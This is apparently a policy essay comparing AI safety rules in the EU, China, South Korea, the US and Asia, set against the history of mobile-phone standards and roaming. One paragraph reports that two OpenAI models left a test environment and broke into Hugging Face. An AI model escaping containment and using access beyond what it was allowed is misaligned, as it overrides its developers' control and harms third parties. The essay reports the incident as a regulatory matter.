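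The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) is much firmer about how companies organise risk management. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the rule that a company must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and independently checking that the arrangements work. The company must also describe this allocation in its framework.

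The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Companies can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but the European Union's 2026 regulation states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The same regulation removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, notes that companies may also show compliance in other ways. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that, as of January 2026, Meta had declined to sign and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed.

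The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

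One incident showed how much regulators depend on what companies tell them. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

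### China: registration before launch

China began with a regulator's rule rather than a broad law. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as public chatbots generally could, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. This filing is the closest thing in AI to a spectrum licence, because a provider cannot lawfully launch the service to the public without it.

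The measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent discrimination, but do not specify a test. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, supplied one in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003, which providers used to prepare their filings. The document then became the basis for the national standard that took effect in November 2025.

In the test that TC260-003 describes, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 listed risks, draws at least 1,000 of them, and checks the model's answers against the 90 per cent threshold. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. Another bank of at least 500 questions covers subjects on which the model should answer, including Chinese politics, culture and history, and the model may refuse no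 more than 5 per cent of these. Without this limit on refusals, a provider could pass by making its model refuse almost everything.

A numerical limit makes the result easy to check, but it is less precise than it looks. If a model's true rate of acceptable answers were 89 per cent, a random sample of 1,000 would show 90 per cent or more about one time in six. The provider also writes its own test questions, within the rules. The test is much better at finding common faults than rare, severe ones, because a rude answer and usable instructions for a weapon each count as one failure out of 1,000.

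Chinese standards are either mandatory or recommended, and a "T" in the code marks the recommended ones. The safety standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is recommended, but it has force because regulators check filings against it. The labelling standard, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory and took effect in September 2025 together with a set of government measures. Providers must put a visible or audible label on much of their AI-generated content and embed a second label, which identifies the provider, in the file's metadata.

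TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, covers dangers that the 31 risks largely leave out, including loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is voluntary, and it recommends measures against these dangers without setting a pass mark. China's written policy therefore covers many of the same extreme risks as the European code, but the test it uses in practice focuses on content.

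China's amended Cybersecurity Law, which includes a provision on AI, took effect in January 2026, but the country still has no single AI law. This may change, because the government announced further AI legislation in November 2026.

### South Korea: a threshold in a decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it is a general law on AI, and it also applies to foreign companies whose services affect Korean users. The act left many details to a presidential decree and to guidelines from the Ministry of Science and ICT, so the ministry settles much of what standards committees settle in Europe.

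The duties depend on the kind of AI. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users they are using it and label the output. Providers of "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care, hiring and loans, need a risk management plan, human oversight and records of what they have done. Developers of the largest systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor for safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry.

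The decree sets the line for those largest systems at 10²⁶ operations of training, and adds criteria on how advanced the system is and how serious its effects could be. A common way to estimate the operations is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token, and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 500 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is five times the European threshold and half the Korean one.

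A threshold based on training compute is easy to apply before anyone has tested the model, but compute is only a rough guide to danger. As developers learn to get the same abilities from less compute, more of the capable models will fall below a fixed threshold.

Enforcement is mild. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars), and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The requirement to appoint a representative in Korea may matter more to a large foreign developer, because it gives the ministry someone to question.

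### Japan, Singapore and India

Japan's AI Promotion Act took full effect in September 2025, and the government adopted a national AI plan under it that December. The act lets the government investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise companies, but it contains no fines. The practical detail is in voluntary guidelines for business and in the Japan AI Safety Institute's guides to safety evaluation. Japan's mobile standard came from a dominant operator with the state's consent. The government also prefers to work through companies on AI, but no single company is in charge.

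Singapore has no general AI law. It offers model frameworks for companies and testing tools, namely AI Verify and its companion for language models, Project Moonshot. The latest framework, from January 2026, covers AI agents. Companies aren't legally required to follow these frameworks, but Singapore can update them far more quickly than the EU can amend a regulation.

India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 recommend relying mainly on existing laws and call for a risk classification that reflects harms seen in India. The government has been stricter about deepfakes. Rules in force since 20 February 2026 require labels and embedded identifiers on synthetic audio and images, and give online platforms three hours to remove unlawful material after an official order.

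### The United States: voluntary federal standards and binding state laws

The United States has no general federal law on AI safety. NIST's risk management framework is voluntary. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests models by agreement with their developers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few dangers, such as help with weapons of mass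 destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or a model that evades its developer's control.

Here the company writes its own safety standard, and the state can seek penalties of up to a million dollars per violation if the company does not follow it. This resembles the American choice to let each mobile operator pick its own technology, and it avoids the European problem of waiting for a committee. But a cautious developer that promises a lot risks more liability than one that promises little.

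New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's law but requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours. But in December 2025 President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so these laws may not last.

### The rules side by side

| Jurisdiction | Legal force | What triggers a duty | Harms that count | Evidence required |
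|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028; standards optional | Use in a listed area or regulated product | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Technical file, risk and quality management, conformity assessment |
| EU, general-purpose models | Binding; code optional | Offering any such model; more duties above 10²⁵ operations | For the largest models, large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Documentation; for the largest models, tests, risk report and incident reports |
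| China | Filing and labelling binding; safety standard formally voluntary | Public generative service that could influence opinion | 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy | Scored answers, checks on training data, official filing |
| South Korea | Binding, with low fines | Generative AI, high-impact use, or 10²⁶ operations | Harm to life, physical safety or fundamental rights | Notices and labels; for the largest systems, risk results sent to the ministry |
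| California | Binding | Training above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Catastrophic risk | Published framework and model report; incident reports |
| New York | Binding from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California, with faster incident reports |
| US federal | Voluntary | None | Risks the organisation identifies | Whatever the developer agrees to provide |
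| Japan | Law without fines; voluntary guidelines | None specific to a model's size | Broad, including harm to rights | Cooperation with government inquiries |
| Singapore | Voluntary | None | Broad | Optional test reports |
| India | Guidelines voluntary; labelling binding | Synthetic audio or images | Deception and unlawful content | Labels and embedded identifiers |

The California and New York rows cover only the laws on frontier models. Both states have other laws that apply to AI, including laws against discrimination.

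### One model in four jurisdictions

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in revenue trains a trillion-parameter model on 33 trillion tokens. That takes about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to cross every threshold in the table. The company offers the model as a chatbot that writes text and makes images, and it has several million users in each place.

**In the EU**, the company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. It appoints a representative in the EU, prepares technical documentation, adopts a copyright policy and publishes a summary of its training data. It also has to mark the chatbot's output as AI-generated in a machine-readable format. If it has signed the safety chapter of the code, it gives the AI Office its safety framework and a report on the model, with the results of its tests for the four main risks. Under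 the code, outside evaluators should generally take part in these tests. The company does not need the Commission's approval to launch.

In China, a company launching a chatbot first files with the internet regulator. The filing contains a security assessment, the terms of service, the company's rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions. TC260-003 calls for at least 10,000 keywords. Officials can test the chatbot themselves and ask for changes. The company also adds visible labels and metadata in the Chinese format. This case is largely hypothetical for American companies, since the leading American developers do not offer their chatbots in mainland China.

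In South Korea, the company must appoint a domestic representative, tell users that they are dealing with AI, and label the output. If the model also meets the decree's other criteria, the company must send the ministry its risk assessment results and describe its system for handling incidents. Korean rules don't prescribe a set of questions or a pass mark.

**In California**, the company publishes its safety framework. With each new model, it also publishes a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators were involved. It sends the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It reports critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Separate state laws require it to publish information about its training data, put invisible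 marks in AI-generated images and offer the public a free tool to detect them.

If the company had instead trained the smaller model from the Korean example, with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, its European and Chinese duties would be the same. In South Korea, it would still have to inform users and label output, but would no longer have to give the ministry a risk assessment. SB 53 would not apply to the model. The AI Office would have a full report on whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, but South Korean and Californian regulators would have no right to an equivalent report.

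### Differences of wording, evidence and substance

These differences can be sorted by what a company would have to change to meet a second region's standard. If only the wording differs, the company can reuse a document after altering the terms. If the required evidence differs, it has to measure or document the same risk again. If the substance differs, the second region covers other risks or models, or demands different behaviour.

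Much of the difference between the EU and California is wording. The EU code's "safety and security framework" and California's "frontier AI framework" both describe how a company finds dangerous abilities, when it acts on them and who is responsible. Both cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A company could use the same tests to write most of both documents. "High-risk" in the EU and "high-impact" in South Korea also cover many of the same uses, such as hiring and credit, though the lists are not identical.

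Differences in the evidence required are more common and cost more. The European report on a model goes to a regulator in confidence and can include details that would be dangerous to publish. California's report is public, so it has to be more general, and a reader cannot use it to check the tests. Discrimination is a concern in both China and the EU, but a Chinese filing needs scored answers to a bank of questions, while the Act's high-risk rules require information about the data and performance of a system in a particular use. Passing the Chinese test might not show a European authority whether a chatbot ranks women's job applications fairly. All four jurisdictions also want people or software to be able to recognise AI-generated images, but a label in the Chinese metadata format does not by itself meet the other three's requirements.

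At least three differences are substantive. Regions disagree about which models are large enough to need a safety assessment, as the example of the smaller model shows. Their rules also cover different harms. A system that unfairly rejects thousands of job applicants can violate the European and Korean rules, but it falls far short of California's definition of catastrophe. Finally, China's list begins with threats to the political order, including content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. None of the other three has such a category in its AI safety rules, and courts in Europe and the United States would protect much of the speech it covers.

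Most of these rules are compatible. A company can meet both the European and Californian rules by doing everything that either requires. The Chinese content rules are harder to combine with the rest, because a chatbot that followed them everywhere would refuse to answer lawful political questions in Paris and Los Angeles. A developer would probably add separate filters, or further training, for the Chinese version. Test results from that version would then be for a different product from the one sold in Europe, even if both used the same underlying model.

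## What makes a split between standards last

The reasons for keeping a standard can differ from the reasons for choosing it. Japan adopted its own digital mobile system, PDC, before anyone knew how far GSM would spread, and Japanese phones remained a separate market for years after GSM had spread across much of the world. AI safety rules in Europe, China and California could also stay separate, depending on what kept the phone standards apart and whether the same forces affect AI.

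### Local fit, users and the cost of switching

A small model shows how these forces combine. Suppose that the value of a standard to a user is

value = local fit + network benefit − switching cost.

Local fit is how well the standard suits a region's frequencies, language, law or industry. The network benefit grows with the number of users, mainly because equipment becomes cheaper and phones work in more places. The switching cost is what users of another standard give up by changing.

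In this example, which uses invented numbers, local fit is 8 for the home standard and 3 for the foreign one, each million users adds 0.01, and switching subtracts 2.

| Standard | Users | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 60 million | 8 + 0.6 | 8.6 |
| Foreign, early on | 100 million | 3 + 1 | 4.0 |
| Foreign, later | 600 million | 3 + 6 | 9.0 |
| Foreign, later, for a home user who switches | 600 million | 3 + 6 − 2 | 7.0 |

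With 600 million users, the foreign standard is the better choice for someone buying a first phone, but the split persists because people who already use the home standard still prefer to keep it.

A single home user gains by switching only if the foreign standard has more than 760 million users. If all 60 million home users switched together, they would add 0.6 to the foreign standard's value, so 700 million existing users would be enough. When the foreign standard has between 700 and 760 million users, all home users would gain by switching together, but none would gain by switching first.

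Negotiation can solve that problem. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares a committee, whose members talk before they commit, with a market in which one company commits and hopes that others follow. In their model, the committee is slower but more likely to reach a common standard, and it does better overall despite the delay. A mixture, in which members negotiate but can also commit on their own, does better still.

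The simple model treats local fit as fixed. In Japan, one company kept increasing it.

### Japan's "Galapagos" phones

*Leading without Followers* (Kushida, 2011) reports that Japanese manufacturers' share of the world handset market by value fell from about 30 per cent in 1990 to less than 5 per cent by 2006. Most of the remaining share was in Japan. The figures exclude Sony Ericsson, a joint venture that withdrew from Japan in 2007 to concentrate on other countries. People in Japan called the local phones "Galapagos" because they had evolved in isolation, like the animals on those islands.

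Kushida puts more weight on how companies competed inside Japan than on PDC's incompatibility, which he argues is not a sufficient explanation. Operators bought phones outright from manufacturers and subsidised them by 300 to 400 dollars each in the mid-1990s. Manufacturers won orders by offering smaller phones and new features, while Nokia and Motorola concentrated on lowering production costs.

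NTT DoCoMo, the dominant operator, also kept upgrading PDC. It told its favoured suppliers about changes in advance, so they had phones ready as soon as the new specification came out. It then barred them for several months from selling those phones to other operators. New models appeared almost monthly, and manufacturers designed each from scratch, so they rarely made enough of any model to bring its cost down.

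Each improvement made the phones more attractive in Japan without making them easier to sell elsewhere. DoCoMo's i-mode service, which began in 1999, let customers send email and pay for content through their phone bills. By December 2003, 67 million of Japan's 80 million mobile subscribers used i-mode or a rival mobile internet service. DoCoMo tried to take i-mode abroad by buying stakes in foreign operators, but it could not persuade them to adopt the whole package of phones, content and billing. Funk found that operators elsewhere also began writing their own specifications and ordering phones to match after the failure of WAP, a proposed global standard for mobile internet.

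Japan's operators opened third-generation (3G) networks in 2001 using global standards, which should have ended the country's isolation. But the dot-com collapse delayed 3G elsewhere by several years, and by the time other countries caught up, Japanese manufacturers were again competing on features useful only at home. This changed with the iPhone, which reached Japan in 2008. By 2009 it had more than 70 per cent of the country's smartphone market, although its camera and Japanese text input were worse than those of local phones. Fujitsu's share of the Japanese phone market fell from 17.9 per cent in 2011 to 8 per cent in 2016, according to Harvard's *Not just Nokia*, and in 2018 the company announced the sale of its phone business.

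Kushida's work is a case study, so it cannot show how much each cause contributed. PDC certainly does not explain the whole decline. Japanese companies' share of the American market fell from almost 80 per cent in the late 1980s to about 20 per cent by 1996, and PDC service began only partway through that period. The years after 2001 are the most useful for a comparison with AI, because the separation continued after Japan adopted a global radio standard. Two regions could likewise adopt the same AI safety standard and remain separate if each kept adding its own test questions, reporting forms and approved auditors.

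### Korea's compulsory phone software

Korea kept foreign phones out with a software rule. WIPI, the Wireless Internet Platform for Interoperability, was a Korean standard for downloading internet content onto phones. The government planned to make it compulsory and exclusive, which would have shut out an American system with more than seven million Korean subscribers, according to the US Trade Representative. In 2004 the two governments agreed that American systems could stay on the market.

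The American system was Qualcomm's BREW. Techdirt's *Korea Realizes Rule To Block BREW Redundant* reported that all three Korean operators planned to use WIPI even without a mandate, partly because it would save them royalties. WIPI therefore had some commercial appeal, but the government still required operators to put it on phones with data services.

Foreign manufacturers could comply by adding the software, but they had fewer Korean sales over which to spread the cost. If adapting a phone cost $10 million, a Korean company selling 5 million phones at home would recover this at $2 per phone, while a foreign company expecting to sell 100,000 in Korea would need $100 per phone. Fudzilla's *South Korea frees up mobile phones* (2008) reported that the cost of the extra software had restricted foreign companies' sales and protected Korean companies.

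In December 2008 the Korea Communications Commission decided to end the requirement on 1 April 2009. It cited global industry trends, according to *Door Opens for Apple iPhone in Korea* (2008). BlackBerry phones went on sale to corporate customers that April. International Business Times reported that a separate rule about domestic technology still held back the iPhone. Regulators cleared the phone in November, and the operator KT planned to start selling it on the 28th, according to Elmer-DeWitt's *The iPhone is headed to Seoul* (2009).

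By then the iPhone had been on sale in the United States for more than two years. The Korean barrier was mostly legal, and the government removed it within months of deciding to do so. But repealing WIPI did not help Apple until the other rule was also removed. An AI developer that faces several local requirements may similarly gain little if a region drops only one.

### Measuring the effect of a single standard

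*The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation* (Gruber and Verboven, 2001) covers 140 countries from 1981 to 1997. Of the 118 with analogue networks, 105 used a single standard and 13 had competing ones. Of the 87 with digital networks, 79 used a single standard and 8 had competing ones.

Gruber and Verboven assumed that mobile use follows an S-shaped curve, with growth that is slow at first, then rapid, then slow again as the market fills. In simplified form, their equation is

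log(users ÷ potential users without a phone) = a + b × years,

where a larger b means faster growth. They then estimated how much competing standards changed b. In the versions of the model that examine new operators' entry most closely, competing analogue standards lowered b by 0.06 to 0.07. That sounds small, but it accumulates. Over ten years, a reduction of 0.07 halves the ratio of users to non-users. If half of a country's potential customers would otherwise have had phones, only a third would.

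This result is not very stable. When Gruber and Verboven also allowed for national income and fixed telephone lines, the reduction was 0.04 to 0.05 in two versions and disappeared in a third. Their estimates for digital standards also suggested slower growth, but eight countries were too few for a reliable answer. Where governments allowed standards to compete, the split remained, and no system had taken a country's whole market.

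Koski and Kretschmer (2005), in *Entry, Standards and Competition*, studied digital networks in 25 industrialised countries between 1991 and 2000. Service began earlier where the government had mandated one standard. It also spread faster, although this appeared only after they corrected for differences in when and why countries launched service. But calls cost more in those countries. Koski and Kretschmer argue that operators with incompatible systems compete harder for new customers, because a customer who would need another phone to switch operators is likely to stay.

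This price effect is plausible in direction but not in size. Taken literally, the paper's preferred estimate means a single standard multiplies prices by more than 200,000. The model probably could not separate the effect of a country's policy on standards from the effects of its other fixed characteristics. Nokia, a major supplier of GSM equipment, also helped fund the research.

Both studies concern standards with network effects, whereas *No double standards* (Schmidt and Steingress, 2022) covers voluntary product standards of every kind, from screw threads to dental implants, which makes it more relevant to safety. It compared trade in a product before and after two countries adopted the same standard, using products without a new common standard as the control group. On average, a common standard increased trade by 0.59 per cent. That effect is small, but countries adopt so many standards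 that together they added 0.30 percentage points to annual trade growth, five times the contribution of tariff cuts. An earlier estimate, in *The trade-enhancing impact of product standard harmonisation* (Schmidt, 2020), was 0.67 per cent, equivalent to the effect of a tariff cut of 2.1 percentage points.

In French customs data, export sales rose by 1.1 per cent among the largest quarter of exporters, with no significant effect on the rest. Schmidt and Steingress explain this by the fixed cost of adopting a standard, which only companies with large sales can recover. Their data cover trade in goods, so the figures may not apply to AI services, but AI developers also face fixed costs for documents, tests and staff.

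### CDMA and the case for competition

Rapid growth is only one test of a policy, because a government that settles on a standard early may shut out a better technology that arrives later. Gruber and Verboven acknowledge this, citing the view that the American approach may have slowed the spread of mobile phones but gave CDMA, which became the basis of the third generation, a chance to develop.

Cabral and Salant (2009) formalize this argument in *Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation*. In their model, two companies try to improve a technology. If they share a standard, either company's improvement benefits both, so each is tempted to leave the research to the other.

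Suppose, for example, that an improved common standard is worth 10 to each company and an unimproved one is worth 6. If the companies start with separate standards and only one succeeds in improving its own, that company can bargain for 12 when they agree on a common standard, leaving 8 for the other. Each company expects its rival to succeed half the time.

- **Shared from the start:** success is worth an extra 4 if the rival fails (10 instead of 6) and nothing if the rival succeeds. The average is 2.
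- **Separate at first:** success is worth an extra 6 if the rival fails (12 instead of 6) and an extra 2 if the rival succeeds (10 instead of 8). The average is 4.

Keeping the standards separate doubles the reward for research. Cabral and Salant show that companies will prefer separate standards when early standardisation would bring them only small gains, and that society can sometimes be better off too. Their model does not show how often society benefits. They add that the costs of having several phone standards fell mainly on operators and manufacturers.

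The history of CDMA only partly supports leaving the choice of standard to the market. Korea's government made CDMA compulsory, and Korean networks were among those that proved it could work. The technology needed a large buyer that was free to choose it, which either a free market or differing national mandates can provide.

Separate AI safety standards could serve as experiments in the same way, with each region copying whatever worked best elsewhere. The results would be harder to judge, however, because the disasters a safety standard has prevented are hard to count, whereas engineers could measure how many calls a CDMA network carried.

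### Which of these forces act on AI

People who use AI get almost no network benefit from a safety standard. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice gains nothing when other people's chatbots follow the same standard. Developers get some benefit, though a weak one, because a widely used standard attracts more auditors, testing tools and worked examples. Faveri and colleagues report that companies are unsure which AI standards to follow and which firms to hire to check their compliance, so developers could use that help.

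Patents are unlikely to do much to prolong a split between AI safety standards. Phones could not meet a mobile standard without using patented inventions, so the owners of those patents had a reason to fight for their own system. Joining the rival systems later required a patent settlement. But a company doesn't need a patented invention to follow a quality management standard or test a model with 1,000 questions. Patents could affect narrower techniques, such as putting invisible marks in images.

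Scarce spectrum licences also helped keep phone standards in place. In Japan, GSM would have needed 10 MHz of spectrum per operator, but the ministry had allocated only 5 MHz to the newer companies. PDC fitted into 5 MHz, and Kushida reports that the ministry wanted to avoid another trade dispute over spectrum. AI has no comparable shortage. China can refuse to register a chatbot, but registering one does not use up a resource that another needs, and officials can change the registration test without reassigning spectrum.

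AI safety also has a different installed base from mobile telephony. AI developers have no masts to replace, and they must test each new model anyway, so a new test method is less of a burden if it arrives with a new model. Even in telephony, old equipment may have been less of an obstacle than it seems. Gruber and Verboven found no significant difference in growth between countries that started with digital networks and those that already had analogue ones. In AI safety, the installed base is mostly laws and institutions. The slow progress of EN 18286 suggests that the EU cannot quickly start again once it has cited a standard, trained officials to apply it and approved assessors.

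Of the forces that kept mobile telephone standards apart, protection of domestic suppliers is the most likely to affect AI safety standards too. A rule that costs every company the same amount still favours those with large sales at home, as WIPI did. Requirements for local-language tests or local assessors could have this effect even if officials care only about safety. One way to judge such a rule is to ask whether a foreign company can satisfy it by making its product safer. A developer can pass a Korean-language test by improving its model's answers in Korean, but it can do much less about a rule that demands domestic technology, like the WIPI requirement that held back the iPhone.

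### When a larger crowd does not help

If the network benefit in the model is zero, the number of users no longer matters. With a local fit of 8 for its own standard and 3 for the foreign one, a region keeps its own whether 100 million or 6 billion people live under the other. With fits of 7.5 and 8, the foreign standard would serve the region slightly better, but a switching cost of 2 outweighs the gain. Growth abroad can't change that result, although it could for phones. The model also has nothing that pushes two similar standards further apart, so neither lasting division nor convergence is automatic.

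Developers still have a reason to want common standards, since they could save money by reusing much of their evidence across regions, but regulators decide whether to adopt them. The operators on the GSM committee would pay for the equipment they were specifying, whereas an AI regulator does not pay for the tests it requires. A regulator will take developers' savings into account only if developers lobby successfully or if it fears that they will withhold their products.

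Large and small developers also have different interests. Suppose meeting each region's rules costs 2 million dollars and a company wants to enter five regions. Separate rules would cost it 10 million dollars, while a common rule would cost 2 million plus any local work. A company with 2 billion dollars in revenue can afford either, and it may not mind a cost that keeps smaller rivals out. If a company has 10 million dollars in revenue, separate rules would take all of it. Small companies therefore need common rules most but have the least influence over them. Even a common standard may mainly help the largest companies if it is expensive to follow, as Schmidt and Steingress's findings suggest.

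Auditors could help end a split between standards or prolong it. A firm that has trained its staff to assess companies against EN 18286 gains if more countries adopt that standard and loses if the EU replaces it. Once every region has its own specialised auditors, they will have a reason to defend the local standard. Regulators would find it easier to align their rules before auditors train their staff in different standards.

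A large market can also spread its rules without an agreement, because companies may find it cheaper to follow that market's rules everywhere than to make separate versions. This is often called the "Brussels effect". In AI, it should be stronger for some rules than for others. A developer normally trains a large model once and can test it for dangerous abilities before releasing it anywhere, so European testing rules may affect the model that everyone uses. Adjusting a content filter for each country is much cheaper than training separate models, so Chinese content rules need not affect users in Paris.

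Rules on extreme risks should therefore converge more easily than rules on content. The European and Californian safety frameworks are similar, which fits this prediction. But the similarity is weak evidence for the Brussels effect, because leading developers were publishing such frameworks before either law required them.

### What divergent AI rules have cost so far

Fritz and Giardini, who oversee Digital Policy Alert, compared 11 AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph and identified 70 different requirements. They matched each requirement to the AI principles that 47 governments had endorsed through the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. More than 30 per cent of China's requirements concerned fairness, compared with 15 per cent of the EU's. Over 40 per cent of the EU's requirements concerned accountability. These percentages only count requirements, and one demanding requirement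 can cost a company more than ten easy ones, so they are a better measure of how much the rules differ than of the burden on companies.

Differing rules on incident reporting could make people less safe. Fritz and Giardini point out that a company may have to send several authorities different information by different deadlines, which takes up time it could spend limiting the damage. A company can meet both California's and New York's deadlines by working to the shorter one, but it may still need to prepare two reports.

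The split may also harm users. Fritz and Giardini argue that people used to AI labels at home may wrongly assume that unlabelled material from abroad is not AI-generated. This is plausible, but they do not measure how often it happens.

The evidence of withheld products dates from about 2024. Meta delayed its AI tools in the EU because of regulatory concerns, and Apple held back its AI features there because of competition law. Apple also removed generative AI apps from its Chinese app store after new rules appeared, and OpenAI left China.

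These cases show that regulation can keep AI products out of a region, but only Apple's removal of apps in China clearly involves rules written for AI. Meta's dispute was mainly about using personal data for training. OpenAI had never listed mainland China among the places it served, and tension between the United States and China explains its decision at least as well as differences in safety rules do. Meta and Apple both brought versions of their tools to the EU in 2025, after a wait of months, compared with more than two years for the iPhone in Korea. A delay can be worthwhile if the company uses it to fix a real problem.

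People easily notice when a famous company withholds a product. Fritz and Giardini expect small firms to be harmed most, since they have less money for compliance. That harm is much harder to measure, because a small company that decides not to enter a region seldom announces it.

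## How the separate mobile networks were joined

Subscribers on incompatible mobile networks could call one another almost from the start, but it took much longer for one phone to work on all of them. Operators first connected their networks behind the radio link and then let each other's customers roam. Manufacturers later put several radio systems into one phone. An attempt to agree on a single world standard for the third generation produced a family of standards, and most of the industry did not settle on one radio system until the fourth.

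### Calls between incompatible networks

When someone with a CDMA phone calls a friend with a GSM phone, neither phone has to decode the other's radio signal, because the operators convert the speech between formats. The caller's phone compresses her voice into digital form and sends it by radio to a base station. Her operator converts it into the standard form that fixed telephone networks use, and sends the dialled number to the friend's operator in a signalling message. That operator looks up where its network last registered the friend's phone and pages it from the base stations there. When he answers, his operator compresses the speech again, in GSM's form, and transmits it in time slots.

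Leiponen notes in *Clubs and Standards* (2005) that a mobile signal travels by radio only as far as the base station and then continues over fixed lines. Mobile operators could therefore use the fixed telephone network's existing format for calls between networks instead of inventing one. They needed to connect to that network anyway, because most of the people their first customers wanted to call had only a fixed phone.

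A common form did not guarantee a connection, because a large operator could cripple a small rival by refusing its calls. Governments therefore limited the right to refuse. The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 obliges every carrier to interconnect. The EU adopted a directive on interconnection in 1997, and the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 128/1999/EC* (1999) lists that directive among the laws that apply to third-generation networks.

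Gandal and colleagues argue that interconnection and good coverage can together substitute for compatibility. Interconnection lets customers call people on other networks, and their phones work wherever their own network has coverage.

Their example is the United States, where rival systems achieved such coverage even though the FCC did not require nationwide roaming. They also see a benefit in the rivalry because CDMA networks offered better data services than GSM networks. Interconnection helps explain how CDMA succeeded despite GSM's early lead.

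Gandal and colleagues accept that compatibility still matters where rival networks differ greatly in coverage, and that a single standard still makes equipment cheaper and the choice of phones wider. They leave the question of whether mandated or market standards did more good to later research, and they say little about the cost of each operator building its own full coverage. If three operators each need 1,000 base stations to cover a thinly populated state, they build 3,000 between them, while operators with compatible networks could share the first 1,000.

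Ericsson's *A new fight*, from the company's official history, says conflicting standards made it "often impossible for Americans to phone each other". That is hard to reconcile with interconnection, which carries calls between networks. The conflicting standards did stop people from taking a phone to a rival network, and gaps in coverage could leave them without service.

Gandal and colleagues' argument applies best within one country. An American operator could acquire licences and build nationwide coverage, but a Danish operator could hardly get a licence in every country its customers visited, so Europeans who travelled needed to use other companies' networks.

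### Roaming agreements and SIM cards

GSM networks shared a radio link and a core-network protocol, so roaming between them mainly required a contract. The International Herald Tribune's *The Standards Battle, or Survival by Numbers* (1999) explains that subscribers could receive calls on their own phone and number through any GSM operator that had an agreement with their home network. By then GSM was in use in 133 countries.

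When the home operator checks a subscriber for a network they are visiting, it also records where the phone is. A caller dials the usual number, and the home network forwards the call abroad. The visited network later sends a record of the visitor's calls to the home operator, which pays for them and charges its customer.

Roaming lets the visited network earn money from masts it has already built, and lets the home operator offer service where it has no licence. However, either operator can refuse, and the number of contracts grows quickly. If every pair of operators signs its own, *n* operators need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 contracts, which is 105 for 15 operators and 44,850 for 300.

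Calls abroad remained expensive despite roaming agreements. Few people chose an operator for its roaming charges, so operators had little reason to lower them. The 1999 decision asked governments only to "encourage" operators to negotiate roaming agreements, and the EU capped the charges in 2007.

A traveller whose phone did not work on a foreign GSM network could move the SIM card to one that did. American GSM networks used different frequencies from European ones, so a European visitor with an older phone could put the card into a rented American phone and keep the same number. Most American CDMA phones stored the subscriber's identity in the phone itself, so their owners could not do this.

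A SIM card worked only on networks that could check it. GSM core networks used a protocol called GSM MAP, while American CDMA and TDMA networks used ANSI-41. RCR Wireless' *Carriers debate making OHG official* lists SIM cards, authentication and roaming among the issues still unresolved after operators had agreed on the main features of third-generation radio.

### Phones with more than one radio

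A phone with a radio for each of two systems can use both without a common radio standard. In 2007 Verizon Wireless, an American CDMA operator, launched the BlackBerry 8830, which had a CDMA radio for use at home and a GSM radio for use abroad, according to RCR Wireless. This did not require operators to change their masts or a committee to choose between the two systems, but Verizon still needed roaming agreements with GSM operators.

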